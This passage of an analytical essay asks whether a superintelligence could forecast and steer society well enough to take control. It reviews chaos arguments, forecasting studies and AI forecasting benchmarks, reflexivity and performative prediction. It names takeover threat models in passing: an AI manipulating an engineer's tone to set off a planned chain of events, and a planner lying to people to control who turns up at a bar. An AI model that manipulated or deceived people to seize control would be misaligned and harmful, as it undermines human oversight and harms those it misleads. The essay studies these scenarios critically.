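5. So a machine with human-level intelligence is impossible.
6. Runaway improvement in AI would require such a machine, because at first the AI would have to persuade people to help it reach very complicated goals. So this is impossible too.

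Landgrebe and Smith mean "impossible" in a mathematical sense. They compare it to the impossibility of solving the halting problem, which would require a program that can tell whether any given program will eventually stop. They also say that machines will never reach even the general intelligence of crows.

The computer scientist William Rapaport objects that Landgrebe and Smith don't prove premise 3. Alan Turing proved that no program can solve the halting problem by showing that such a program would lead to a contradiction. Landgrebe and Smith instead argue that each known kind of mathematical model is inadequate. To rule out new kinds, they rely on the opinions of famous physicists such as Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg. Rapaport also points out that the textbook on complex systems they cite says such systems *can* be understood.

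Simon objects to premise 1 because emulation can mean two things. A computer model may produce storms that behave like real hurricanes even if it can't predict where a particular hurricane will hit land. In the same way, a machine could have human-level intelligence without copying any particular person's brain. He also doubts that complexity is unique to living things, since a neural network shows several of the seven features during training.

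Developments since the book came out also count against it. One section argues that "conversation machines are doomed to fail". The following year, an anonymous reader's review, Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023), cited language models as counter-evidence. AI systems now converse fluently on almost any subject, so somebody has built whatever mathematical model a machine needs to do this.

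A sceptic could give up the claim about building AI but keep premise 3, and argue that even a superintelligence could not model a society. Whether that is right depends on how good the model has to be. Simon takes Landgrebe and Smith to require predictions accurate enough for the task, and asks whether people can cope with complex systems such as hurricanes and stock markets. If they can, they do it with rough and often faulty models, which should be enough for a machine too. If they can't, a machine could match them without coping with such systems.

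Rapaport argues that a useful model has to leave most things out. A balloonist who tried to track every atom of gas would have no time to fly the balloon. He adds that an AI that failed to understand a pun "might still 'rule the world'".

### Does the argument prove too much?

Arguments from chaos hold that a superintelligence's plans would fail because plans depend on predictions, chaos is everywhere, and no one can predict chaotic systems for long. The most common reply is that the same reasoning would rule out human planning, yet some human plans have succeeded. The United States landed astronauts on the Moon eight years after President Kennedy set the goal, and a worldwide vaccination campaign eradicated smallpox.

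The weak step in the argument from chaos is the assumption that a plan has to predict the chaotic parts of the world. The Moon programme did not need to forecast launch-day weather years ahead, because managers could delay a launch. A reader of Heninger and Johnson's essay on LessWrong made the same point about AI, saying that a capable system asked to solve a problem would look for plans "that do not rely on predicting unpredictable things". Planners can sometimes also suppress chaos by making small, frequent corrections.

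This reply refutes the claim that chaos makes long-term planning impossible, but not AI Impacts' weaker main claim that extra intelligence is worth less where chaos is strong. The success of human plans does not show how much better a superintelligence's plans would be. AI Impacts also rejects Barak and Edelman's conclusion that people with narrower AI tools could compete with a superintelligence, because people are bad at many things that are not inherently unpredictable.

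The reply also doesn't work for the story in which an AI changes an engineer's tone of voice and foresees everything that follows. That plan depends on exactly how each person in a chain reacts, and the AI makes no corrections along the way. Nobody has ever carried out a plan like this, so there is no human success to count against the argument from chaos.

For less extreme plans, how much a superintelligence could improve on human planning depends on how much predictable structure people have missed. If they have already found most of it, a superintelligence might plan only slightly better than a well-run government, but if they have missed a lot, it could do much better before chaos limited it. Meteorologists had studied hurricanes for generations, and AI forecasts still gained about a day of lead time. Whether political forecasts could improve similarly has to be judged from the forecasting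 record on world events, because chaos theory gives no figure for it.

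## How much further a better forecaster can see

Forecasters have put probabilities on wars, elections and prices for decades, and researchers have checked many of those forecasts against what happened. If skilled forecasters can see much further ahead than others, a superintelligence might see further still, but it would gain little if the best people already do about as well as anyone could.

### Scoring a forecast

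The usual measure is the *Brier score*, the average squared gap between a forecast probability f and the result o, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = average of (f − o)²

Suppose someone gives an 80 per cent chance to a ceasefire, 30 per cent to a change of prime minister and 10 per cent to a government defaulting on its debt, and only the ceasefire happens. The squared gaps between forecast and outcome are 0.04, 0.09 and 0.01, and the score is their average, about 0.047. A perfect forecaster would score 0, and anyone who always said 50 per cent would score 0.25.

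If the best use of the available information puts the chance of an event at p, a forecaster who says f should expect a score of

p(1 − p) + (f − p)².

The first term is the irreducible error, and the second is the forecaster's own mistake. When p is 80 per cent, the best possible forecaster scores 0.16 on average, and a worse one who says 60 per cent scores 0.20. But the event fails to happen one time in five, and then the worse forecaster gets the better score. Telling good forecasters from lucky ones therefore takes a lot of questions.

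Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) is a typical comparison. Good Judgment sells forecasts by people with unusually good records, and Polymarket is a prediction market, where people bet on events and the price serves as a probability. On the day before the election, Good Judgment's forecasts for 16 races scored 0.086 and Polymarket's prices scored 0.101 (lower is better), assuming the Democrat won an undecided race in Alaska. About 40 per cent of the gap came from Iowa, where Good Judgment gave the Democratic winner a 52 per cent chance and the market gave him 43 per cent. The races were not independent, because a good night for Democrats nationally would favour whichever forecaster had leaned towards them.

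### Experts and superforecasters

In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the Cold War was going (Harford, 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). He spent about two decades collecting probability forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. His book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) reports that they did only slightly better than random guessing and worse than simple rules that extended recent trends. Those who drew on many ideas did better than those who explained everything with one big theory. For forecasts roughly five years ahead, the experts' accuracy was close to chance.

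Tetlock found much better forecasters in a tournament that IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, ran from 2011 to 2015. His team recruited thousands of volunteers and each year named the most accurate 2 per cent "superforecasters". Most of them stayed well ahead in later years, so their results were not just luck. According to *Superforecasting* (2015), by Tetlock and Dan Gardner, superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than ordinary volunteers looking 100 days ahead.

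The superforecasters did this mostly with public information. The average superforecaster scored higher on intelligence tests than about 80 per cent of the population, compared with about 70 per cent for the ordinary volunteers. Much of their advantage in forecasting came from habits such as looking up how often similar events had happened and frequently revising their forecasts. A fairly small difference between people thus tripled how far ahead they could see, which gives some reason to expect a superintelligence to see much further. But 300 days is less than a year, and the tournament included hardly any questions about longer periods.

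### Why the gains might shrink

Barak and Edelman argue in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* that better information processing helps less the further ahead one forecasts, because the world is less predictable over longer periods. Eventually, they argue, a sophisticated forecaster does no better than someone using a rule of thumb. Their examples are weather and economic forecasting. They also cite Tetlock's advice to work on questions in a "Goldilocks zone", where effort improves the forecast, rather than on questions that are easy enough for a simple rule or too hard for anything to help.

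Suppose one forecaster captures half of the predictable variation in some quantity, and a better one captures nine-tenths. If 80 per cent of the variation is predictable a month ahead, they score 0.40 and 0.72 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting the average. If only 5 per cent is predictable ten years ahead, they score 0.025 and 0.045. The better forecaster still captures nearly twice as much, but neither forecast is much use. How quickly predictability falls depends on the quantity. A country's population, for example, is far easier to predict ten years ahead than its share prices.

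Barak and Edelman conclude that AI will have a large advantage in jobs like engineering, where others can judge each piece of work on its merits, and little advantage in setting a company's or country's strategy for years ahead. As evidence, they use the scores that Swedish men in various occupations had received in the army's entrance tests:

| Occupation | Average score | Standard deviations above average | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
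|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 | 640 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 | 530 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 | 568 |
| CEOs, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 | 802 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 | 679 |
| CEOs, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 | 675 |

The people who plan furthest ahead earn more than doctors but score lower. Barak and Edelman say that if leadership depended mainly on quick reasoning, leaders would score in the top 0.1 per cent, about three standard deviations above average.

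This is weak evidence. Doctors also score far less than three standard deviations above average, and that doesn't show that medicine needs little intelligence. Among the CEOs, average scores rise with the size of the firm. The figures also reflect who gets these jobs, which depends on ambition and connections as well as ability, and they don't measure how well anyone's plans turned out. Barak and Edelman reply that boards pay CEOs so much that they would surely hire cleverer ones if it helped. Even if so, that applies only to differences between people, which are small compared with the difference between people and a superintelligence.

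AI Impacts objects that people also do badly at things that are not inherently unpredictable, and that objection applies here too. A ten-year business plan may fail because of something nobody could have foreseen, or because the board overlooked a fact in a public report. A superintelligence would have no advantage in the first case and a large one in the second, and we can't tell from the Swedish data how common each is.

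In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams of them, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They think that forecasts of such events have a high irreducible error and that people are already close to it. In chess, by contrast, the best humans were far from the limit. Their claim is bolder than Barak and Edelman's, and easier to test, because it covers forecasts a few months ahead as well as long-term ones.

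### Have AI systems caught up?

In late 2025 the best human forecasters still had a clear lead over AI. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of the evidence, gives results from that October for ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's continuing test of AI forecasters. Superforecasters had a better difficulty-adjusted Brier score (0.081) than the language model GPT-4.5 (0.101). *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reports that the statistician Nate Silver expected AI to take 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected it to take one or two.

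Nine months later, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were "statistically indistinguishable" from superforecasters. The best system, built by Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines forecasts from several language models.

Each round of ForecastBench has 500 questions. Half are "dataset questions", which a program generates from records such as share prices and counts of armed clashes. The rest are "market questions", which come from prediction markets and forecasting websites and more often need judgement about one-off events. AI systems had matched superforecasters on dataset questions by May 2026. Cassi's system then became the first to rank above them on market questions.

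"Statistically indistinguishable" is a weaker claim than "equal". It means that a gap as large as the one observed would not be surprising if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate. The Institute says the results are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

Critics object that the human scores are old. Thirty-nine superforecasters answered the questions once, in July 2024, and only 57 of their market questions have been settled since. The AI systems answered later questions, so the Institute compares the two groups indirectly, by measuring each against the market price on its own questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly revised their forecasts, although research has found that they do better in teams. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in this dispute, but its criticism is fair. The Institute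 planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, but no results had appeared by early December.

The other main objection is that AI forecasters may be copying market prices. Everyone who answers a market question, human or AI, sees a market price from ten days before the forecast is due. Good Judgment points out that GPT-4.5's answers had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw.

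Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, analysed 423,396 forecasts on market questions and found that 442 of the 527 forecasters tested were significantly less accurate than the market. After a correction for the number of tests, none was demonstrably more accurate. This benchmark was slightly harder to beat than a copied market price, because the analysis used the price on the day forecasts were due, which no forecaster had seen.

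Some of the scores are on ForecastBench's own scale, the Brier Index, where 50 is the score for always guessing 50 per cent and 100 is perfect foresight:

| Forecaster on market questions | Brier Index, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| The Institute's own language models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who copies the price they see | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters (2024) | 75.6 |
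| Cassi's best system | 76.6 |

The Institute's models had fewer tools than the systems that companies enter, but they would still have forecast better by copying the market price. Cassi's system and the superforecasters each come out ahead of the market if tested alone. Dominus thinks testing them alone is fair because others had singled them out before the analysis, but the evidence that any AI on ForecastBench can beat the market is still thin.

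An AI that only matches market prices gives a planner no advantage over anyone else who looks them up. Good Judgment describes a Financial Times test on US interest rate decisions in which an AI system did about as well as the market, but its output stated that it had relied heavily on market data. Market prices are hard to beat, however, because they combine the knowledge of many people, and half of the market questions on ForecastBench have prices within five percentage points of 0 or 100, which leaves little room for improvement.

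### Ten professionals against ten bots

The forecasting website Metaculus runs a more direct comparison, in which people and AI systems answer the same new questions. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* reports that 173 bots took part in the spring of 2026. Metaculus picked the ten bots that did best on 198 questions, combined their forecasts, and compared the result with a team of ten professionals on 99 other questions. The professionals had three days to answer each question and could discuss it with one another. The bots couldn't see the professionals' forecasts.

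For a yes-or-no question where the answer turns out to be yes, the bots' score is

100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability).

The bots' average score was close to −20 in mid-2025 and close to −0.26 in the summer of 2026, according to *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). If the professionals gave 80 per cent to something that happened, the bots would score −20 by giving it about 65 per cent, and about −0.26 by giving it 79.8 per cent.

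| Season | Bots' average score against professionals | Was the professionals' lead significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

In its July 2026 criticism of ForecastBench, Good Judgment could still say that the professionals had won all of Metaculus's contests "by a large margin". That lead has almost disappeared, although the summer result is imprecise. By a rough calculation from Wilson's figures, the true difference could be about six points in either direction.

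Individually, people still forecast better than bots. In a combined ranking of single forecasters, professionals took the top four places and six of the top ten in the summer, down from nine of the top ten in the spring. Adding bots to a team stops helping beyond a certain point. A team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08.

AI systems have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, an open tournament with about fifty questions a season. Alexander, in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, reports that a system from the company Preseen came third in the spring of 2026. He considers humans and AI tied there because luck plays such a large part. By 20 August, AI systems held five of the top ten places in the summer Cup, including first.

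de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, withdraws his claim of a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best people. He works with Preseen, so he is not a neutral observer, but he gives a plausible reason for the change. In half an hour an AI can do research that would take him a week. To answer one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. People often have to use judgement because a full analysis would take too long, and an AI can simply do the analysis.

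### A ceiling or a crossing point?

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has held so far, because no AI has clearly beaten a team of trained people. But this was also true in 2024, when the AI systems were worse than people. If people are close to the limit of forecasting accuracy, AI systems should stop improving once they catch up; otherwise they should go on to overtake people. In either case their scores would be roughly equal for a while, so we can't tell from the 2026 scores whether people are close to the limit.

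One way to tell them apart is to look at disagreement. If two forecasters have the same information and both use it perfectly, they must give the same probability. If they give different probabilities, a and b, then averaging the two produces a Brier score that is lower than the average of their separate scores by exactly

(a − b)² / 4.

Suppose a team of professionals gives an event a 60 per cent chance and an AI gives it 80. Whether or not the event happens, a forecast of 70 per cent will have a Brier score 0.01 better than the average of their two scores. If the team and the AI are equally accurate overall but often differ by that much, averaging their forecasts would beat both of them, so neither can have reached the limit of forecasting accuracy. Tetlock could have drawn a similar conclusion about the Cold War experts without waiting to see who was right. Agreement is harder to interpret,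 since two forecasters may agree only because both copied the market.

Researchers can also give an AI more time to think and see whether its forecasts improve. In the spring tournament, Metaculus entered eight pairs of bots that differed only in how much reasoning they did, and the one that reasoned more won every time. Against the other Metaculus bots, GPT-5.1 scored 11.3 points with extra reasoning and 4.6 without it. None of these bots was among the ten best, so they may have had room to improve that the leading systems no longer have. The same experiment with the leading systems would be far more informative, particularly if the organisers repeated it for events a month, a year and three years away. Barak and Edelman's argument implies that extra reasoning should help less with more distant events.

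The simplest test is to keep running the contests. Wilson found no significant change in the bots' score between spring and summer 2026, but each result is so uncertain that a real improvement could easily go undetected in a single season. If the bots stay level with the professionals for several years while their underlying models get much better at everything else, Narayanan and Kapoor will probably be right. The professionals would have to forecast without AI, though. Top forecasters already use it for research, according to de Neufville, so a tie could otherwise mean that both sides are improving together.

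Earlier estimates of the limit have been too pessimistic. A reader of Tetlock's 2005 book could reasonably have concluded that political events were close to unpredictable, but within ten years superforecasters had predicted them much better than that conclusion implied, using public information. Even if superforecasters now make the best possible use of public information, an AI that had read a cabinet's private messages could beat them without reasoning any better.

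### Forecasting the effect of an action

Besides forecasting what will probably happen, a planner has to forecast what would happen if it took one action and not another. Contests like ForecastBench mostly don't test this second kind of forecast.

Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, starts from the view that AI has matched top humans on ordinary questions, and asks how far this extends to other kinds. A *conditional* forecast gives the chance of one event if another happens, such as the chance of a stock market crash if the Democrats win an election. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI systems did significantly worse on such questions than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander spoke to in November 2026 thought the systems had improved but were still behind the best superforecasters.

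Even a good conditional forecast can mislead a planner. The Democrats might win *because* the economy is already doing badly. A bad economy would then be likely after a Democratic victory even if Democratic policies were good for it. A forecaster can try to remove this effect by comparing cases that are alike in every other important way, such as the state of the economy before the vote. Ten such yes-or-no factors give 1,024 combinations to forecast, which is too many for a panel of people but not for an AI. Alexander knows of at least one company that does something like this, but of no study showing how well it works.

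Causal forecasts are hard to check because nobody can rerun an election with a different winner. The Forecasting Research Institute is therefore testing AI systems on Freeciv, a computer game about building civilisations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what follows. The tests will show whether AI systems can distinguish causes from coincidences, at least in a world with fixed rules.

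### The forecasts that failed

Forecasters have done badly at predicting AI progress. Todd (2026) compared 18 months of predictions with what happened in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

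Many of the misses were large. In August 2025, Todd predicted that AI would reach 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. This was a bolder forecast than most, but the score had reached 94 per cent by September. Superforecasters expected the combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had reached $100 billion by July. In a survey from December 2024, the typical AI researcher did not expect AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

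Forecasters did no better when the event was only months away. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters put the chance of AI solving a Millennium problem that year at 5 per cent. This forecast alone proves little, since things with a 5 per cent chance do sometimes happen, but so many errors in the same direction are hard to explain as bad luck.

Part of the explanation is that good forecasters usually assume things will stay much as they are. Metaculus tells its own bots to give extra weight to the status quo, because "the world changes slowly most of the time". This assumption works well for most questions about elections and prices, but fails when something is changing fast. Todd's early forecasts were too low partly because he was unsure whether a recent speed-up in AI would last, and often assumed something halfway between the old trend and the new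 one.

The failure has mixed implications for a superintelligence. A takeover would probably happen during a period of very rapid change, when ordinary forecasting methods work worst, and existing AI forecasters have the same weakness as people. But others did better than the superforecasters on these questions, so the superforecasters were clearly not at the limit of what could be predicted. Events have since moved at 70 to 90 per cent of the pace described in *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 that many readers considered extreme.

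However, it is easy to pick out the successful forecasters afterwards. Company leaders also had inside knowledge and a reason to sound optimistic, so their success may not carry over to other subjects. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly predicted that AI would not yet have a large effect on employment or economic output.

### Beyond a few years

Almost all of this evidence comes from forecasts of events less than a year or two away. The spring Metaculus questions were about events between January and May 2026, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. A plan to take control of a society might take much longer, and there is very little evidence about how well anyone can forecast that far ahead.

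EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports an analysis of about a million questions and contracts from four forecasting platforms, with forecasts made hours to years ahead. Events generally happened about as often as the forecasts implied, although they had systematic errors in some important areas. But forecasts can pass this test without being very informative. If it rains on 30 per cent of days, someone who forecasts a 30 per cent chance of rain every morning will pass, but their forecasts won't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella.

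*Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2023), by Tetlock and colleagues, is one of the few studies of much longer periods. It scored predictions that experts made in 1988 and 1997 for 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Specialists did better than non-specialists at predicting which countries would get nuclear weapons, but no better at predicting which borders would change. Specialist knowledge can therefore improve forecasts many years ahead, at least on some subjects. However, Tetlock deliberately chose things that change slowly, and a planner may care more about sudden events such as coups and financial crises.

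Nobody can yet run a test like this on a modern AI. A ten-year forecast made in 2026 can't be scored until 2036. Researchers can ask a model about the past instead, but its training data may already include what happened. Developers could avoid this by training a capable model only on text written before, say, 2010, and asking it about the following decade. They would have to keep all later text out of the training data, and the model would have far less text to learn from.

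## Forecasts and policies that change what people do

A forecast about people can change what they do if they hear of it, and so can a policy that relies on one, whereas Clairaut's forecast of Halley's comet had no effect on the comet. *Reflexivity* is the tendency of social systems to change in response to beliefs and forecasts about them. In the model of steering, the state x(t) includes what people expect, so publishing a forecast is an action, u(t), and may alter the outcome the forecaster was trying to predict. Forecasting contests mostly avoid this problem because hardly anybody changes their vote on account of a forecast on Metaculus, but a planner that acts on its forecasts can't avoid it so easily.

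### Prophecies that fulfil or defeat themselves

In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), the sociologist Robert Merton contrasts the same comet with an imaginary bank in 1932. The bank is sound, but like any bank it can't repay all its depositors at once. When a rumour spreads that it is insolvent, the depositors queue to withdraw their savings, and the bank becomes insolvent. Merton defines a *self-fulfilling prophecy* as a false belief that leads people to act in ways that make the belief true.

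He called the opposite a "suicidal prophecy", one that fails to come true because it changes people's behaviour. For example, if a traffic app tells every driver which road is fastest, so many may take that road that it jams (*Dissecting Performative Prediction*, 2026).

The evidence from real banks is mixed. Michael Biggs's *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2011) reviews studies of American banks before federal deposit insurance. In the panic of 1893, researchers could not distinguish banks that suspended withdrawals and later reopened from banks that had no trouble, which suggests that runs hit sound banks. But there is little evidence that runs often destroyed them. In the Chicago panic of 1932, the setting for Merton's story, the banks that failed already differed in basic ways from those that survived. Sound banks kept the confidence of their large depositors, who knew more about the banks'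 finances.

Experiments show more clearly that false beliefs can have real effects. Biggs gives these averages from reviews of many studies:

| Belief | Outcome | Effect (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Patients know that their painkiller may be a dummy | Less pain | 0.27 |
| Patients think a dummy painkiller is real | Less pain | 0.85 |
| Teachers think randomly chosen pupils have high potential | Higher IQ test scores | 0.32 |
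| Israeli army instructors think the same of trainees | Better performance | 0.86 |

An effect of 0.32 means that 63 per cent of the favoured pupils scored above the median of the others. But outside experiments, teachers' expectations mostly match pupils' earlier results, so teachers rarely hold false expectations for pupils to live up to.

A false belief can also fade. In a follow-up to Music Lab, Salganik and Watts reversed the download counts partway through, so that the least popular songs appeared to new visitors to be the most popular. The worst songs gained downloads and the best lost them, but over time the very best songs climbed back up the ranking.

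### What traders believe

The investor George Soros (2014), in *Fallibility, reflexivity, and the human uncertainty principle*, applies the idea to financial markets. He argues that people's overall view of a situation they are part of is always partly wrong, and that their mistaken views change the situation. For example, if investors believe that markets are efficient, they invest differently, which changes the market but doesn't necessarily make it more efficient.

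Option pricing is a good example. An option is a right to buy or sell something later at a price fixed now. In 1973 Fischer Black, Myron Scholes and Robert C. Merton, the sociologist's son, published a formula for what an option should cost. Traders used it to look for options that seemed underpriced or overpriced, and their trades moved prices towards the formula. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) cites research by Donald MacKenzie and Yuval Millo, who concluded that the model "made itself true". After the stock market crash of October 1987, however, traders began paying more for protection against another crash, and prices moved away from the formula again.

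Soros concludes that a society's future is much harder to predict than its past is to explain. But he also says that understanding reflexivity helped him anticipate the 2008 financial crisis. One investor's account of his own success is weak evidence. Still, if he is right, reflexivity mainly hinders forecasters who ignore it, and a superintelligence would probably take it into account.

### Patterns that break when someone uses them

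Like a public forecast, a policy can change what people do, even if nobody announces anything. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas criticised governments for using patterns in past data to predict what a new policy would do. The patterns come from people's decisions, and people decide differently once the policy changes. Economists call this argument the *Lucas critique*.

Lucas's best-known target was the idea that a government could buy lower unemployment with higher inflation. Suppose that unemployment, in per cent, is

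6 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation).

In a hypothetical country, inflation has varied between 0 and 4 per cent for decades, and people have always expected 2. A statistician finds that each extra percentage point of inflation goes with half a point less unemployment. The government therefore raises inflation to 6 per cent permanently, expecting unemployment to fall from 6 per cent to 4. Unemployment falls at first, but then workers and firms come to expect 6 per cent inflation and set wages accordingly. Unemployment returns to 6 per cent, while inflation stays higher than before.

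In the late 1960s, Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps thought about why people accept a wage, and warned that the trade-off between inflation and unemployment would disappear if governments relied on it. More powerful statistics could not have shown this, because expectations never changed in the old data and so nobody could measure their effect. Inflation and unemployment then rose together in the 1970s, although expensive oil was also a cause. The Lucas critique is thus a strong argument against a planner who extrapolates from past behaviour, but a much weaker one against a planner who understands what people want and how they form expectations.

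*Goodhart's law* is a broader claim. In 1975 Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, remarked that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it for control. Suppose a lender notices that people with few credit cards are more likely to repay, and starts to favour them. Applicants who learn of this will close some cards, which improves their scores without making them more likely to repay. Soviet managers who falsified their reports were responding to the same kind of incentive.

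The damage depends on why the pattern held. A lender who favours people with higher incomes loses less, because someone who takes a better-paid job to get a loan is also better able to repay it. A planner therefore has good reason to look for causes rather than correlations.

### A public forecast can still be correct

A published forecast about people can be right even if they react to it. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani proved this for forecasts of prices in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), and Herbert Simon proved it for election polls in a separate paper the same year.

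Suppose that some voters like to back a winner, so a candidate's share of the vote depends on the share, p, that a pollster publishes beforehand:

f(p) = 0.40 + 0.2p.

If the pollster publishes 0.40, the candidate gets 0.48, and if the pollster publishes 0.48, the candidate gets 0.496. Both forecasts are wrong because voters reacted to them. If the pollster publishes 0.50, voters still react, but the candidate gets 0.40 + 0.10 = 0.50. This forecast is correct because the pollster allowed for the reaction. Mathematicians call such a value a *fixed point*. Solving p = 0.40 + 0.2p gives p = 0.40/0.8 = 0.50.

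A correct forecast exists even if the response isn't a straight line, as long as it is continuous, meaning it has no jumps. Call the response f, a function that turns a published share p between 0 and 1 into a real share between 0 and 1. The real share can't be below the published one at p = 0 or above it at p = 1, so f(p) − p is at least zero at p = 0 and at most zero at p = 1. Because f is continuous, f(p) − p must equal zero at some p from 0 to 1, and that forecast is correct. This also covers forecasts that people react against. If f(p) = 0.8 − 0.6p, for example, a published forecast of 0.50 is again correct. For forecasts of many quantities at once, Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon relied on a more general result, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem.

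The proof shows that a correct forecast exists, but a forecaster also has to find it. The economist Alfonso Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, stresses that this requires knowing the whole response function, including how far people will believe the forecast. If voters in the example trust the pollster only half as much, so that f(p) = 0.40 + 0.1p, publishing 0.50 produces 0.45. The correct forecast is about 0.444.

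The proof is also less general than it may look. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) studied a market economy in which people are uncertain about the future. He found that even if the economy is otherwise well behaved, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

There may also be several correct forecasts. Palacio-Vera distinguishes "trackers", who do what they expect others to do, like depositors in a bank run, from "hermits", who do the opposite, like drivers avoiding traffic. If all the depositors are trackers, "nobody will withdraw" and "everybody will withdraw" can both come true. While the depositors are still waiting for a sign, a forecaster who stays silent can't work out which will happen from any amount of data about the bank. A forecaster whom they all believe can make either forecast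 true by announcing it. Palacio-Vera finds that a correct public forecast may therefore be possible among trackers even where a correct private one is not.

### The El Farol bar

The proof fails if people's response jumps. In 1994 the economist Brian Arthur described 100 people who like to go to El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe, on the same night each week. Those who go enjoy the evening if fewer than 60 people turn up, and otherwise wish they had stayed at home.

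Now suppose somebody publishes a forecast of attendance and everyone believes it. If the forecast is below 60, all 100 people go, and if it is 60 or more, nobody does. Attendance is therefore always 100 or 0, and no forecast can be correct, because a forecast of 100 empties the bar and a forecast of 0 fills it. A forecaster who publishes last week's attendance every week will be wrong by 100 people every time. Scriven's contrary person, who hears a prediction and does something else, poses the same problem on a smaller scale.

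In Arthur's version, nobody publishes a forecast. Each person has several rules of thumb for predicting attendance, such as "the same as last week" or "the average of the last four weeks", and follows whichever has worked best lately. When Arthur simulated this, attendance kept changing from week to week but averaged about 60, so an outsider could have forecast the average quite well.

The jump is also a rather artificial assumption, since real people don't all mind a crowd equally. Suppose their limits are spread evenly between 50 and 70 people. Writing p for the forecast as a share of the 100, the share who go is 1 when p is below 0.5, 0 when it is above 0.7, and in between

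f(p) = (0.7 − p)/0.2.

This function has no jumps, and it has a fixed point at 0.7/1.2, or about 0.583. A forecast of 58 people is nearly right, because 60 turn up. But if the forecaster publishes 60 the following week, 50 people come. Publishing 50 brings all 100, publishing 100 brings nobody, and from then on attendance alternates between 0 and 100. A correct forecast exists, but a forecaster who publishes each week's attendance as the next week's forecast moves further away from it.

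All of this assumes that everybody sees the same forecast. A planner who could message people individually might invite 59 of them and keep the rest away by lying that the bar will be full.

### Retraining a model that changes its own data

Many organisations now face the forecaster's problem at El Farol. A bank trains a model on past loans and uses it to set interest rates. Those rates affect who defaults, and the bank trains its next model on the results. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) shows when this process settles down.

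They write θ for the settings of the model and D(θ) for the data that result when the organisation uses it. The loss ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly the model does on a piece of data z. Each time the organisation retrains, it picks the model that would have done best on the data its last model produced:

θ(t+1) = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) over data from D(θ(t)).

Whether this settles depends on three numbers.

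- ε (sensitivity) is the most that the data can shift when the model changes by one unit.
- γ (strong convexity) is how sharply the loss curves upwards on either side of the best model.
- β (smoothness) is how much the slope of the loss can change when the model or the data change by one unit.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining always settles on a single model if

ε < γ/β.

The condition requires that people react weakly to a change in the model, relative to how sharply the loss rises away from the best model. Each round of retraining then multiplies the distance to the final model by at most εβ/γ, which is less than 1. If the condition fails, retraining may never settle. When the model is a single number and the loss is its squared error, β and γ are equal, so the condition becomes ε < 1. Here ε is the absolute value of the slope of people's response, so the voters' response (slope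 0.2) satisfies the condition and the drinkers' response (slope −5) does not.

They call the final model *performatively stable*, because it is the best model for the data it produces. A stable model need not be *performatively optimal*, which means having the lowest loss of any model when each is judged on the data it would produce. The difference matters a good deal for AI, and adding numbers to their example shows why.

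Suppose a bank has equal numbers of risky and safe borrowers. If it treated them all the same, 65 per cent of the risky ones and 35 per cent of the safe ones would default. A borrower with a higher predicted risk pays more interest, and so becomes more likely to default. Each percentage point of predicted risk above 50 per cent raises the actual risk by a quarter of a point, and each point below 50 lowers it by the same amount.

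| Model | Predicted risk (risky, safe) | Real risk (risky, safe) | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 70%, 30% | 70%, 30% | 0.210 |
| Optimal | 80%, 20% | 72.5%, 27.5% | 0.205 |

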